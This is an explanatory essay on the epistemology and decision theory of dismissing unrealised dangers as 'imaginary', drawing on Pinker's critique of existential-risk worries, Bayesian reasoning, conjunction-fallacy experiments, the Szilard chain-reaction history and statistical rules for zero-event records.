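# Is a risk's being imaginary a good reason to dismiss it? Unrealised dangers and the problem of unlimited hypotheticals

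## What it means to call a risk imaginary

An unrealised danger is a harm that someone has described but that has not yet occurred, such as a war in which two countries fire nuclear weapons at each other, or a large asteroid hitting a modern city. Governments, companies and private people have to decide how much money and attention to give such dangers without a count of past cases to guide them. People often respond that a danger is only imaginary, or hypothetical, and that nobody need act on it. Judging that response involves both epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what people have good reason to believe, and decision theory, which studies how to choose when the outcome is unknown.

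Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, probably gave the fullest popular statement of the dismissal in a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He begins by observing that writers have added runaway nanobots, hostile artificial intelligence (AI), home-made viruses and particle colliders that destroy the Earth to older fears of overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war. He disputes the assumption that thinking about more catastrophes does no harm because the worst result would be a few unnecessary precautions. He does not promise that no catastrophe will come.

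Pinker thinks false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He holds that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. The possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The great powers still refuse to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and Pinker thinks one reason is that they want to keep that option against other supposed threats, such as cyberattacks.

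Pinker also argues that people have limited money, brainpower and capacity for worry, and that climate change and nuclear war already require a great deal of all three. Listing those two dangers with exotic scenarios, whose probabilities are tiny or unknown, can only weaken the sense of urgency, in his view. Drawing on psychology, his own field, he adds that people are poor at judging small probabilities and instead play scenarios through in their minds. Two scenarios that are equally easy to picture may then seem equally likely, so that a science-fiction plot causes as much worry as a real hazard. And the more ways people can think of for things to go wrong, the more likely they think it is that something will.

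The essay cites no experiment that measured the dilution itself, such as one testing whether people care less about climate change after hearing about colliders. It is also unclear whose worry is scarce. Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, a hostile line-by-line reply to the book chapter behind the essay, points out that Pinker conflates specialists with the general public. This matters to the scarcity argument because a few dozen researchers can study an unlikely hazard without using up much of anyone else's worry.

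Pinker regards fatalism as the greatest danger of all, because people who conclude that humanity is finished have no reason to give anything up to save it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the grim outlook meant they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. The survey shows that the two attitudes go together, but not that warnings cause people to give up. In the second part of the critique, Torres replies that fear can also motivate people, and gives a personal example, having been drawn into the field by worry about human extinction. Neither the survey nor the anecdote shows which effect is larger.

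Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often a civilisation collapses, so Pinker concludes that when an expert puts the probability of such an event at 0.01 or 0.00001, the figure is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Some scientists plot past wars or cyberattacks by size to get a better estimate, and find that they roughly follow a power law, in which extreme events are very rare but not astronomically so. Pinker answers that the few data points at the extreme end scatter too widely to support an estimate, and that we can conclude only that very bad things can happen. He thinks the subjective figures tend to run high, because frightening examples come easily to mind and because commentators who predict disaster look serious while calmer ones look naive.

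Torres disputes that these events are so improbable, and cites an informal survey of experts by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19 percent. The survey shows that some specialists reject Pinker's description, but it does not resolve his complaint about where such figures come from, because the 19 percent is also drawn from opinions. Torres also argues that knowing that very bad things can happen is enough to justify modest spending on research. This is close to what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls a mere possibility argument, which draws a practical conclusion only from the fact that something may occur.

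Pinker wants people to rank threats, find ways to reduce them and act, which he presents as the opposite of complacency. He puts climate change and nuclear war at the top, as real and far from solved. He ranks mass starvation and resource exhaustion lower because farming, falling birth rates and markets are already reducing those threats. He compares annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, a date-handling fault that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000.

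### Four meanings of "imaginary"

Someone who calls a danger imaginary may mean any of four things, and they call for different replies.

Someone who calls a risk imaginary may mean that the danger has not happened yet. When an airline receives a new type of aircraft, that type has never crashed. Other airliners have, though, and an insurer can use their record to price a policy before the first passenger boards. When someone judges a new case by how often something happened in past cases, those past cases are called a reference class.

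A stronger claim is that nobody has ever observed an instance of the danger. A company that pays pensions for life would lose money on a customer who lived to 130. There is no record of anyone reaching that age, but the company can reason from figures on how death rates change among people over 100.

"Imaginary" can also mean that there is no evidence of the danger and no known mechanism that could produce it. For example, a person breaks a mirror and expects seven years of bad luck. Bad luck is common, but nothing connects it with the mirror.

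Finally, the speaker may mean that the feared event is impossible. A small child in the bath is afraid of going down the plughole with the water. The hole is only a few centimetres wide, so the child cannot fit. No further experience of baths could change that.

Impossible events never happen, but some events that have never happened are possible, such as the first crash of a new aircraft type. Whether an event is unprecedented also depends on how broadly someone describes it. The first crash of a new airliner has no precedent if it is described as a crash of that model, but it has many if it is described as a jet crash. Much of the disagreement about novel dangers is over which description to use.

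Pinker's own usage covers more than one of these meanings. He does not dismiss a danger just because it has yet to occur. He calls the threat of nuclear war unmistakable, although no two nuclear powers have ever fought one, and he writes approvingly of tracking asteroids so that engineers can nudge them off course. In a letter about his critics, published on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he contrasts climate change with the existential threat from AI. He calls climate change "real" and says nearly all climate scientists accept it, but he calls the AI threat "completely hypothetical" and says most AI researchers dismiss it. "Hypothetical" here seems to mean lacking evidence and expert support.

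The same sense appears in a passage by Steven Pinker that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Pinker complains that people who fear AI ignore every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination", and that their ignorance multiplies along a "chain of hypotheticals" as they add one doubtful assumption to another. For example, if a forecast needs ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the whole forecast has about a 35 percent chance of being right.

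By September 2026 Pinker's language was nearer to "impossible". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stands by the word "preposterous" for most of the doom scenarios, though he grants in the subtitle that the dangers of AI are real. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the AI danger seriously, answered at length in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

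Behind the word, whichever meaning a speaker has in mind, there are usually one or more of these objections:

1. The danger has never happened, so nobody has good reason to expect it.
2. Anyone can imagine endlessly many other dangers just as easily, so nobody has reason to act on this one in particular.
3. The people who worry about this danger have not justified putting it first.

### Risk, uncertainty and degrees of belief

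Testing these objections takes a few ideas from economics and probability theory, none of which needs more than multiplication.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk" from "uncertainty", which ordinary speech lumps together. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. Under uncertainty they do not know this, generally because the situation is too unusual for them to assemble such a group. A speculative danger is an unrealised danger for which no agreed frequency or well-tested model gives a probability, so it falls under uncertainty in Knight's sense.

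Knight thought people could still act under uncertainty. He observed that someone facing a single decision puts an opinion into the form "so many successes in so many trials" and treats it like any other probability. Known risks can also be pooled, so an insurer with ten thousand houses on its books can predict its total losses quite well without knowing which houses will burn. Sensible people do something similar when they treat one gamble as part of a lifetime of gambles. Knight's one exception was a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life, because someone who loses everything has no later gambles to make up for it. The most extreme speculative dangers, those that threaten a whole society, resemble that exception.

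The opinion Knight describes is what philosophers now call a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A credence of 0 means certainty that something is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means that it seems as likely as not. Pinker's "readout" of subjective confidence is also a credence. A person's credence before considering a particular piece of evidence is their prior, and Bayes' rule specifies how much the evidence should change it.

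Suppose a householder has a water sensor under the kitchen floor, and one morning its alarm sounds. Based on the age of the pipes, the householder's prior probability of a leak on any given day is 0.01. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.05 if there is none, because condensation can also set it off.

Over 10,000 such mornings, we would expect a leak on 100, and the sensor would sound on 90 of those. It would also sound on 495 of the 9,900 mornings without a leak. There would be a leak on 90 of the 585 mornings with an alarm, so an alarm should raise the householder's credence in a leak from 1 percent to about 15 percent. The alarm is good evidence, but a leak is still less likely than not because leaks are rare.

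A shorter route to the same answer uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18. Bayes' rule then reads:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a leak are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or again a probability of about 15 percent. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises a credence and one below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the supposed evidence is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, so it should not change the credence, however striking it may be.

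What the householder should do depends on the stakes as well as the credences. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an untreated leak would cause £6,000 of damage, and a plumber who charges £150 would certainly find and stop it. Before the alarm, ignoring the possibility of a leak has an expected loss of 0.01 × £6,000, or £60, so calling the plumber is a waste of money. After the alarm, the expected loss is about £920, so the call is well worth making, even though the plumber will probably find nothing wrong.

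In this example the householder could check every number against experience. The multiplication works the same way for a speculative danger, but people may disagree about the credence by a factor of a thousand, as with the 0.01 and 0.00001 in Pinker's essay. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, the higher credence gives 10 million expected deaths, several times the number of people who die on the world's roads in a year. The lower credence gives 10,000, less than a hundredth of annual road deaths.

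## Whether a danger can be ignored because it has only been imagined

Written out in full, the objection that a danger has never happened runs like this:

1. The danger has never occurred.
2. What has never occurred exists only in the imagination.
3. What exists only in the imagination gives nobody a reason to act.
4. So people can ignore the danger.

Each premise sounds reasonable alone, but steps 2 and 3 use "exists only in the imagination" in different senses. In step 2 it describes an event, such as a fire that has not broken out. In step 3 it describes the grounds for a belief. Fearing a fire merely because you have pictured one is a poor reason to buy an extinguisher. The two steps connect only if every belief about a future harm rests on imagination alone, which is false. A frayed cable or a smell of burning is a real reason to expect a fire that has not yet started.

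If we keep to the meaning in step 2 throughout, the argument rules out all prevention, because nobody can prevent a harm that has already happened. It would rule out fitting a smoke alarm in a kitchen that has never had a fire, or vaccinating a child who has never had measles.

The natural answer is that other kitchens have burned and other children have caught measles. This is a good answer, but a critic who gives it abandons step 3 by accepting that similar cases can give people a reason to act before this particular harm occurs. The critic then needs some further reason to reject other kinds of indirect evidence, such as a known mechanism or a laboratory measurement. Taken literally, the argument also counts against doing nothing, because the money a town hopes to save by not building a flood barrier is as unrealised as the flood.

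### Imagination as the source of a belief

Few people who call a danger imaginary would object to smoke alarms, which guard against fires that haven't happened, so it is fairer to read them as questioning where the belief in the danger came from. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It tries to undermine a belief by showing that whatever produced it would have done so even if the belief were false. If a man learns that he believes there are burglars downstairs only because he dreamed it, he has lost his reason for believing it, although there may still be burglars.

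Suppose a novelist writes a story in which a new machine destroys a city, and novelists are just as likely to write that story if the machine is harmless as if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the story should not change a reader's credence that the machine is dangerous. The debunking argument therefore removes a reason to raise that credence but gives no reason to lower it. A reader whose prior was 1 in 1,000 should still be at 1 in 1,000 after reading the story, and if the harm is large enough, that probability may justify some spending. The critic also has to show, case by case, that the belief had no other source.

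Psychologists have tested a related claim, that scenarios change people's probability estimates when they should not. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman relied on the rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. For example, any year in which an earthquake causes a deadly flood is also a year with a deadly flood.

In April 1982, 245 students at the University of British Columbia estimated the chances of various events in 1983, on a nine-point scale running from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. For each event, one group judged the outcome alone and another judged it together with a possible cause. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. The figures below are geometric means, a kind of average that suits numbers of very different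 sizes.

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | With a cause added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) | 1.4 |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russian invasion of Poland) | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36% (dramatic rise in oil prices) | 1.6 |

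In every row, the more detailed event got the higher probability, even though adding detail can't make an event more probable. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a web essay, notes that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the question that mentioned only a break in relations to mean a break without an invasion.

The causal link seems to matter most. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, 58 percent of students thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had one. When the man over 55 was a different person, so his age didn't help explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29 percent. They found that adding a cause or motive tends to make the combination seem more likely when the addition is plausible but would not have come to mind unprompted. That may be why the oil question showed a smaller effect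 than the diplomatic one, since anyone who pictures a collapse in oil use probably thinks of prices anyway.

Gigerenzer (1991), the best-known critic of this research, disputes that such answers are errors. If probability means long-run frequency, a single event such as a diplomatic break in 1983 has no probability, and no answer about it can be wrong. But someone deciding whether to prepare for the event still has to judge how likely it is. A government that accepted both of the forecasters' figures would pay over three times as much to insure against a break accompanied by an invasion as against a break of any kind, although the cheaper policy would cover everything the more expensive one did.

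Merely imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, although they had learned nothing about either candidate from the exercise.

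People can also elaborate a danger by listing the ways it might happen, which psychologists call unpacking. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler found that unpacking an event raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" to be more probable than death from "natural causes", though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

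Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take such a list as a hint from the experimenter. They asked each person to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's telephone number. The experimenter had not chosen the digits, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100 percent. The effect did not depend on anyone drawing attention to a particular answer, though it was weaker when they asked for frequencies instead of probabilities.

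Pinker's remark that people expect more trouble the more ways they can imagine it fits this finding. But raising an estimate is a mistake only if the original had already allowed for the added cause. If an engineer has considered only floods as a threat to a dam, and a colleague points out that it stands on a geological fault, the engineer should raise the estimated chance of failure. Reassuring lists have a similar effect. People give a patient a better chance of survival after reading the ways the patient might survive, so someone who dismisses a danger by listing everything that would stop it seems more convincing for the same reason.

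The experiments therefore support part of the debunking argument. A detailed, coherent story can make an event seem more likely without providing any evidence, even to professional forecasters. But adding a cause multiplied the estimates by only 1.4 to 3.4, far less than the thousandfold gap between the two probabilities in Pinker's essay. A film or a long novel may well distort judgment more than a single added clause, but these results don't justify cutting an estimate to zero.

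### When people cannot picture the danger

The conjunction experiments also do not show which of the two estimates was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have put the chance of a diplomatic break too high, or those who read the bare question may have put it too low because they did not think of an invasion. Neither event took place in 1983, but that hardly helps to choose between two estimates that were both below half a percent.

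Tversky and Kahneman also describe how thinking in scenarios can make trouble seem too unlikely. People tend to favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A planner can easily picture every step working, yet each added step lowers the chance that the whole plan succeeds. Pinker's complaint about chains of hypotheticals in forecasts of doom therefore applies equally to a safety plan in which ten things have to go right.

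Trying and failing to picture a harm can also make it seem less likely. Psychologists at Arizona State University told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. One group was given symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and another was given symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease made the first group think they were more likely to catch it and the second group think they were less likely to. The chance of infection doesn't depend on how easy the symptoms are to picture, so if we correct for imagination, we should sometimes raise our estimate of a risk, particularly for harms that are abstract or slow.

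A more basic reply to the debunking argument is that how someone came to think of a hypothesis is a separate question from what now supports it. A detective may suspect the gardener because of a dream and then find the gardener's fingerprints on the safe. The dream is worthless as evidence, but it does not make the fingerprints any less valuable.

### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction

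The atomic bomb is the standard example of a danger that began in fiction. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and was fascinated, but took it for fiction. Some of the novel's physics was real. Physicists had known since the early 1900s that radioactive elements give off enormous amounts of energy, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission. By the First World War, the chemist Frederick Soddy estimated this energy at nearly a million times what anyone had previously obtained from the same weight of matter. But the energy came out extremely slowly, and nobody knew how to speed it up.

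On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, discussed splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester. In the popular version of the story, he declared nuclear chain reactions impossible, and within twenty-four hours Szilard had worked out how to make one. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls the computer scientist Stuart Russell telling it that way.

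Reports of the speech give a different picture. In The Times's account the next day, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, Rutherford called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". A report in the journal Nature, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), uses the phrase "the merest moonshine". According to a press cable in a New Zealand newspaper, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

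None of these reports mentions a chain reaction. The surviving versions also differ on how far ahead Rutherford was looking. Badash and colleagues quote one in which he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, but in a 1939 biography he says he believed we were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercial scale. The twenty-four hours are also doubtful, because Szilard recalled only that he had the idea in the autumn of 1933.

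The remark was correct about the method under discussion. Two of Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had built a machine that fired protons at lithium. When a proton reacted with a lithium nucleus, it released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used in physics). But Rutherford explained in a 1936 lecture that only about one proton in a hundred million caused this reaction. If each proton carries one million electronvolts, the machine uses about six million times as much energy as it releases. Several American scientists agreed with him in the newspapers. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley was more hopeful and thought it was "purely a matter of marksmanship", but atomic power did not come from improving the aim.

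Szilard found a way around the calculation. As he remembered it, he was waiting at a red light in London, thinking about Rutherford's speech, when it occurred to him that an element might give off two neutrons whenever one neutron split its nucleus. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. Two neutrons could split two more nuclei and release four neutrons, then eight. After 81 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter has to supply only the first neutron, so the energy wasted on shots that miss no longer matters. Europhysics News (2011) also distinguishes between single reactions, about which Rutherford was right, and a chain reaction, which changes the situation.

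Szilard then had a possible mechanism but no element to make it work. His first candidate was beryllium, which published measurements suggested was heavy enough to break apart, but one of the measurements was wrong and beryllium turned out to be stable. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the laws of a chain reaction, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. That March he sent some pages of Wells to Sir Hugo Hirst, head of the General Electric Company, commenting that "all this is moonshine", but that writers might prove better forecasters than scientists. He granted that the physicists had conclusive arguments against new sources of energy at present, but he was not sure "whether they do not miss the point".

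The evidence came almost five years later, in December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electronvolts. Frisch confirmed it by experiment on 13 January 1939, and within months physicists had found that the splitting nucleus also gives off neutrons. From then on, the case for taking the bomb seriously rested on measurements that other laboratories could repeat, and it did not depend on what Szilard had been reading in 1932.

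Rutherford himself may not have dismissed the danger. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks he deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities. But he had privately told a friend that he slept soundly, because anything of the kind would have happened long ago on a planet this old. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether the remark to Hankey was a real intuition or idle talk, and these few hints seem too little to establish that he deliberately concealed his views.

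Even if the popular version were accurate, it would prove little. People have cited Szilard so often as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, published an investigation into whether the basic story is true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the 72-page study, by Katja Grace. But people remember the story because the bomb worked. Alexander, who had once liked it as a warning against overconfidence, points out that one failed dismissal shows only that dismissals can fail, which hardly anyone denies. Experts have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. To learn anything general, we would need to know how often such dismissals fail, and anyone who looks for a failure will find one whether failures are common or rare.

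Some warnings about atomic energy came to nothing. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested to a colleague that the right detonator might start a wave of disintegration through all matter and turn the whole Earth into helium or similar gases. His picture was at least as vivid as Wells's bombs, and he knew much more physics than Wells. Nobody could have told from the two pictures alone which one described a real danger.

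The objection is still right about vividness, since being easy to picture doesn't make a danger more probable. To guard against this effect, a listener can first estimate the chance of the outcome happening in any way at all, and then give no detailed scenario a higher figure. The fact that someone first imagined the danger isn't evidence for or against it. In June 1945, a month before the first test, nobody had ever exploded an atomic bomb, so the explosion was still as imaginary, in the sense of step 2, as it had been in Wells's novel, but physicists had already been running chain reactions for two and a half years.

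## When the absence of evidence is evidence of safety

A critic can argue from experience that if a danger were real, something would have gone wrong by now, and nothing has. This objection is stronger than saying the danger was only imagined, because the absence of harm so far is evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong it is.

The householder's water sensor stays silent with probability 0.1 if there is a leak and 0.95 if there is none, so the likelihood ratio for a silent morning is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. Silence cuts the odds of a leak from 1:99 to about 1:940, and the householder's credence from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

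Not seeing a sign makes a danger less likely exactly when the sign is more likely with the danger than without it. If the sign is less likely with the danger, its absence makes the danger more likely. Songbirds often go quiet when a hawk is near, so a walker who hears no song has some reason to think a hawk is nearby.

If finding a sign of something would raise a person's credence in it, looking for the sign and not finding it must lower that credence, though perhaps by very little. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false as a general rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has a short proof, which the economics website Econlib reproduces. The person's credence before looking is a weighted average of what it would become if they found the sign and what it would become if they did not, so if one of these is higher than the average, the other must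 be lower.

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in a 2009 paper, with fossils as his main example. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived. Suppose there is an even chance that similar creatures lived even if the species do not share an ancestor, and that any such creature has only a 1 percent chance of leaving a fossil that somebody has found. Finding an intermediate fossil is then twice as probable if the species share an ancestor (1 percent against 0.5 percent), so it doubles the odds that they do. Finding none has a probability of 99 percent if they share an ancestor and 99.5 percent if they do not, so it lowers those odds by about half a percent. It would take about 138 independent gaps of this kind to cancel one find.

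### Arguments from ignorance

Since John Locke, logic textbooks have listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. An example is claiming that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, holds that such reasoning is often respectable in everyday life, though he also discusses abuses, including the Salem witch trials and the McCarthy hearings.

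In one of Walton's examples, the timetable for the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle does not mention Hatfield. A passenger can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because the timetable would list Hatfield if it did. Philosophers call a source like this epistemically closed. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* gives the principle as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true", but also presents some good arguments from ignorance for which it need not hold.

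Few records are as complete as a timetable. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, imagine someone organising a staff picnic who reports that a colleague, Smith, "hasn't said that he's not coming". We learn nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, Smith is coming. In between, our confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies. A record's closure, or completeness, is therefore a matter of degree, which probability theory can handle.

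The ghost argument has much the same form as the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects, and the drug argument can be quite reasonable. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. On this account, the ghost argument is weak because ghosts seem improbable to begin with and we doubt that any test would detect them.

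For the drug, the answer depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a test catches 70 percent of toxic drugs and clears 90 percent of safe ones, and the drug is as likely to be toxic as not. A positive result should raise our confidence that the drug is toxic from 50 to about 88 percent, while a negative result should raise our confidence that it is safe from 50 to only 75 percent. Hahn and colleagues show that, from an even prior, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one if the test does better than guessing and is better at clearing safe drugs than at catching toxic ones.

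They also tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on subjects such as privatising public transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced one of the speakers should now be. Arguments for a claim averaged 4.53 and arguments against it 4.27. The source made about nine times as much difference. Arguments from sources like passers-by in a television street interview averaged 3.21, while those from sources like a research body averaged 5.58. In Oaksford and Hahn's earlier experiment, people also found fifty tests more convincing than one.

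A second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, included arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts. When a library catalogue did not list a book as absent, the students rated the inference that it was on the shelf at 6.16. When the catalogue did not list the book as present, they rated the inference that it was missing at 4.0. If the form alone made such arguments bad, the first should not have been rated higher.

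These ratings show that people respond to the right features of an argument. The dialogues gave no probabilities from which to calculate a correct answer, so the ratings don't show that people adjust their beliefs by the right amount.

### Thirty quiet years

Suppose an engineer thinks a new kind of reservoir is equally likely to have a dangerous flaw or not. Only the flaw can cause a disaster, and if it exists, the probability of a disaster is the same every year, independently of what happened in earlier years. The reservoir then operates for 30 years without a disaster.

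If the flaw would cause a disaster with a 10 percent chance each year, the probability of 30 years without one is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 0.042. Without the flaw, that probability is 1. The prior odds were 1 to 1, so the new odds are 0.042 to 1, and the engineer's credence in the flaw falls from 50 percent to about 4 percent. The table repeats the calculation for rarer disasters.

| Yearly chance of disaster, if the flaw is real | Probability of 30 quiet years, if the flaw is real | Credence in the flaw afterwards | Chance of disaster in year 31 |
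|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 0.41% |
| 1% | 74% | 42.5% | 0.43% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 49.2% | 0.05% |

The last column is the credence in the flaw multiplied by the yearly chance. At the start, the engineer should have put the chance of a disaster in the first year at 5 percent for the top-row flaw and 0.5 percent for the middle-row flaw. After thirty quiet years, the two are almost equally worrying, because the record has greatly lowered the first figure and only slightly lowered the second. It would take about 315 quiet years to bring credence in the 1 percent flaw down to 4 percent.

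The same reasoning applies to someone who starts out more sceptical. If the engineer's prior for the 10 percent flaw had been 1 in 1,000, the 30 years would have reduced it to about 1 in 24,000. "It would have happened by now" is therefore a very good argument against dangers that would strike often, but a poor one against a catastrophe that would come once in a thousand years. Many of the dangers that people call imaginary are of the second kind.

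### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

The engineer had to specify the yearly chance in advance. Statisticians can avoid this with a simple rule called the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, presented the rule to doctors.

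To see where the 3 comes from, let *p* be the probability of the event in each trial. The chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, since any larger value would make it lower. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so *np* is about 3 at the upper limit.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate much above 3 percent, but not a rate of 1 or 2 percent. For the reservoir, 30 quiet years put the upper limit on the risk at about 10 percent a year.

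This limit is the highest chance that fits the record reasonably well, so it is usually too high as a best estimate. Suppose one operation has killed 1 patient in 100 and another has killed none in 100. Using the plain frequency for the first and the rule of three for the second gives 1 percent and 3 percent, which makes the operation with no deaths look more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in comparisons, and adds that the rule's overestimation compounds when people combine probabilities. If each of ten parts in a machine has passed 300 tests, the rule gives each part a chance of failure of up to 1 percent. Combining those limits gives the whole machine a chance of nearly 10 percent, but it is very unlikely that all ten parts are that unreliable.

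The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth century, gives a best estimate instead of a limit. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For something that has never happened, this is 1/(*n* + 2), so after 30 years without a disaster, the chance of one in the next year is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. The result is the same as if the record included two more years, one with a disaster and one without.

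Laplace's formula follows from Bayes' rule if, before the first trial, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. That is a strange prior for most disasters. It implies that a reservoir's yearly chance of failure is as likely to be above 90 percent as below 10 percent, which few people would believe. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, but noted that anyone who understood what makes the sun rise would be far more confident than the formula allows.

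Other priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, for example, gives a chance of about 1.6 percent for a disaster in year 31, half of Laplace's figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the prior on existing knowledge instead. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because deliberately cautious estimates can backfire in later calculations.

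### When a quiet record is weak evidence

Both rules assume that each trial has the same chance of producing the harm and that somebody would have noticed the harm if it had occurred. Where these assumptions fail, a long record without harm may be very weak evidence of safety.

The clearest case in which a clean record is no evidence of safety is a technology that nobody has built. It cannot have caused a disaster, however dangerous it would be, so the probability of a clean record is 1 either way and the likelihood ratio is 1. The rule of three can't be used, because it would require dividing by zero. Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of disaster in the first year if applied by year, but 92 percent if applied month by month. These figures come entirely from the prior and the choice of time unit, so they are no use as a warning either. People have to judge the technology by other evidence,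 such as how its parts behave in tests or what happened with similar machines.

A long delay between cause and harm has a similar effect. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure. Ten years after a factory started using asbestos, its workers would probably have no cases, just as they would if asbestos were harmless. The same problem arose with the safety of beef after BSE spread among British cattle, one of the episodes that Cummings (2015) mentions in a paper on "no evidence" statements in public health. The human disease takes years to appear, so the first years without cases showed little about whether beef was safe.

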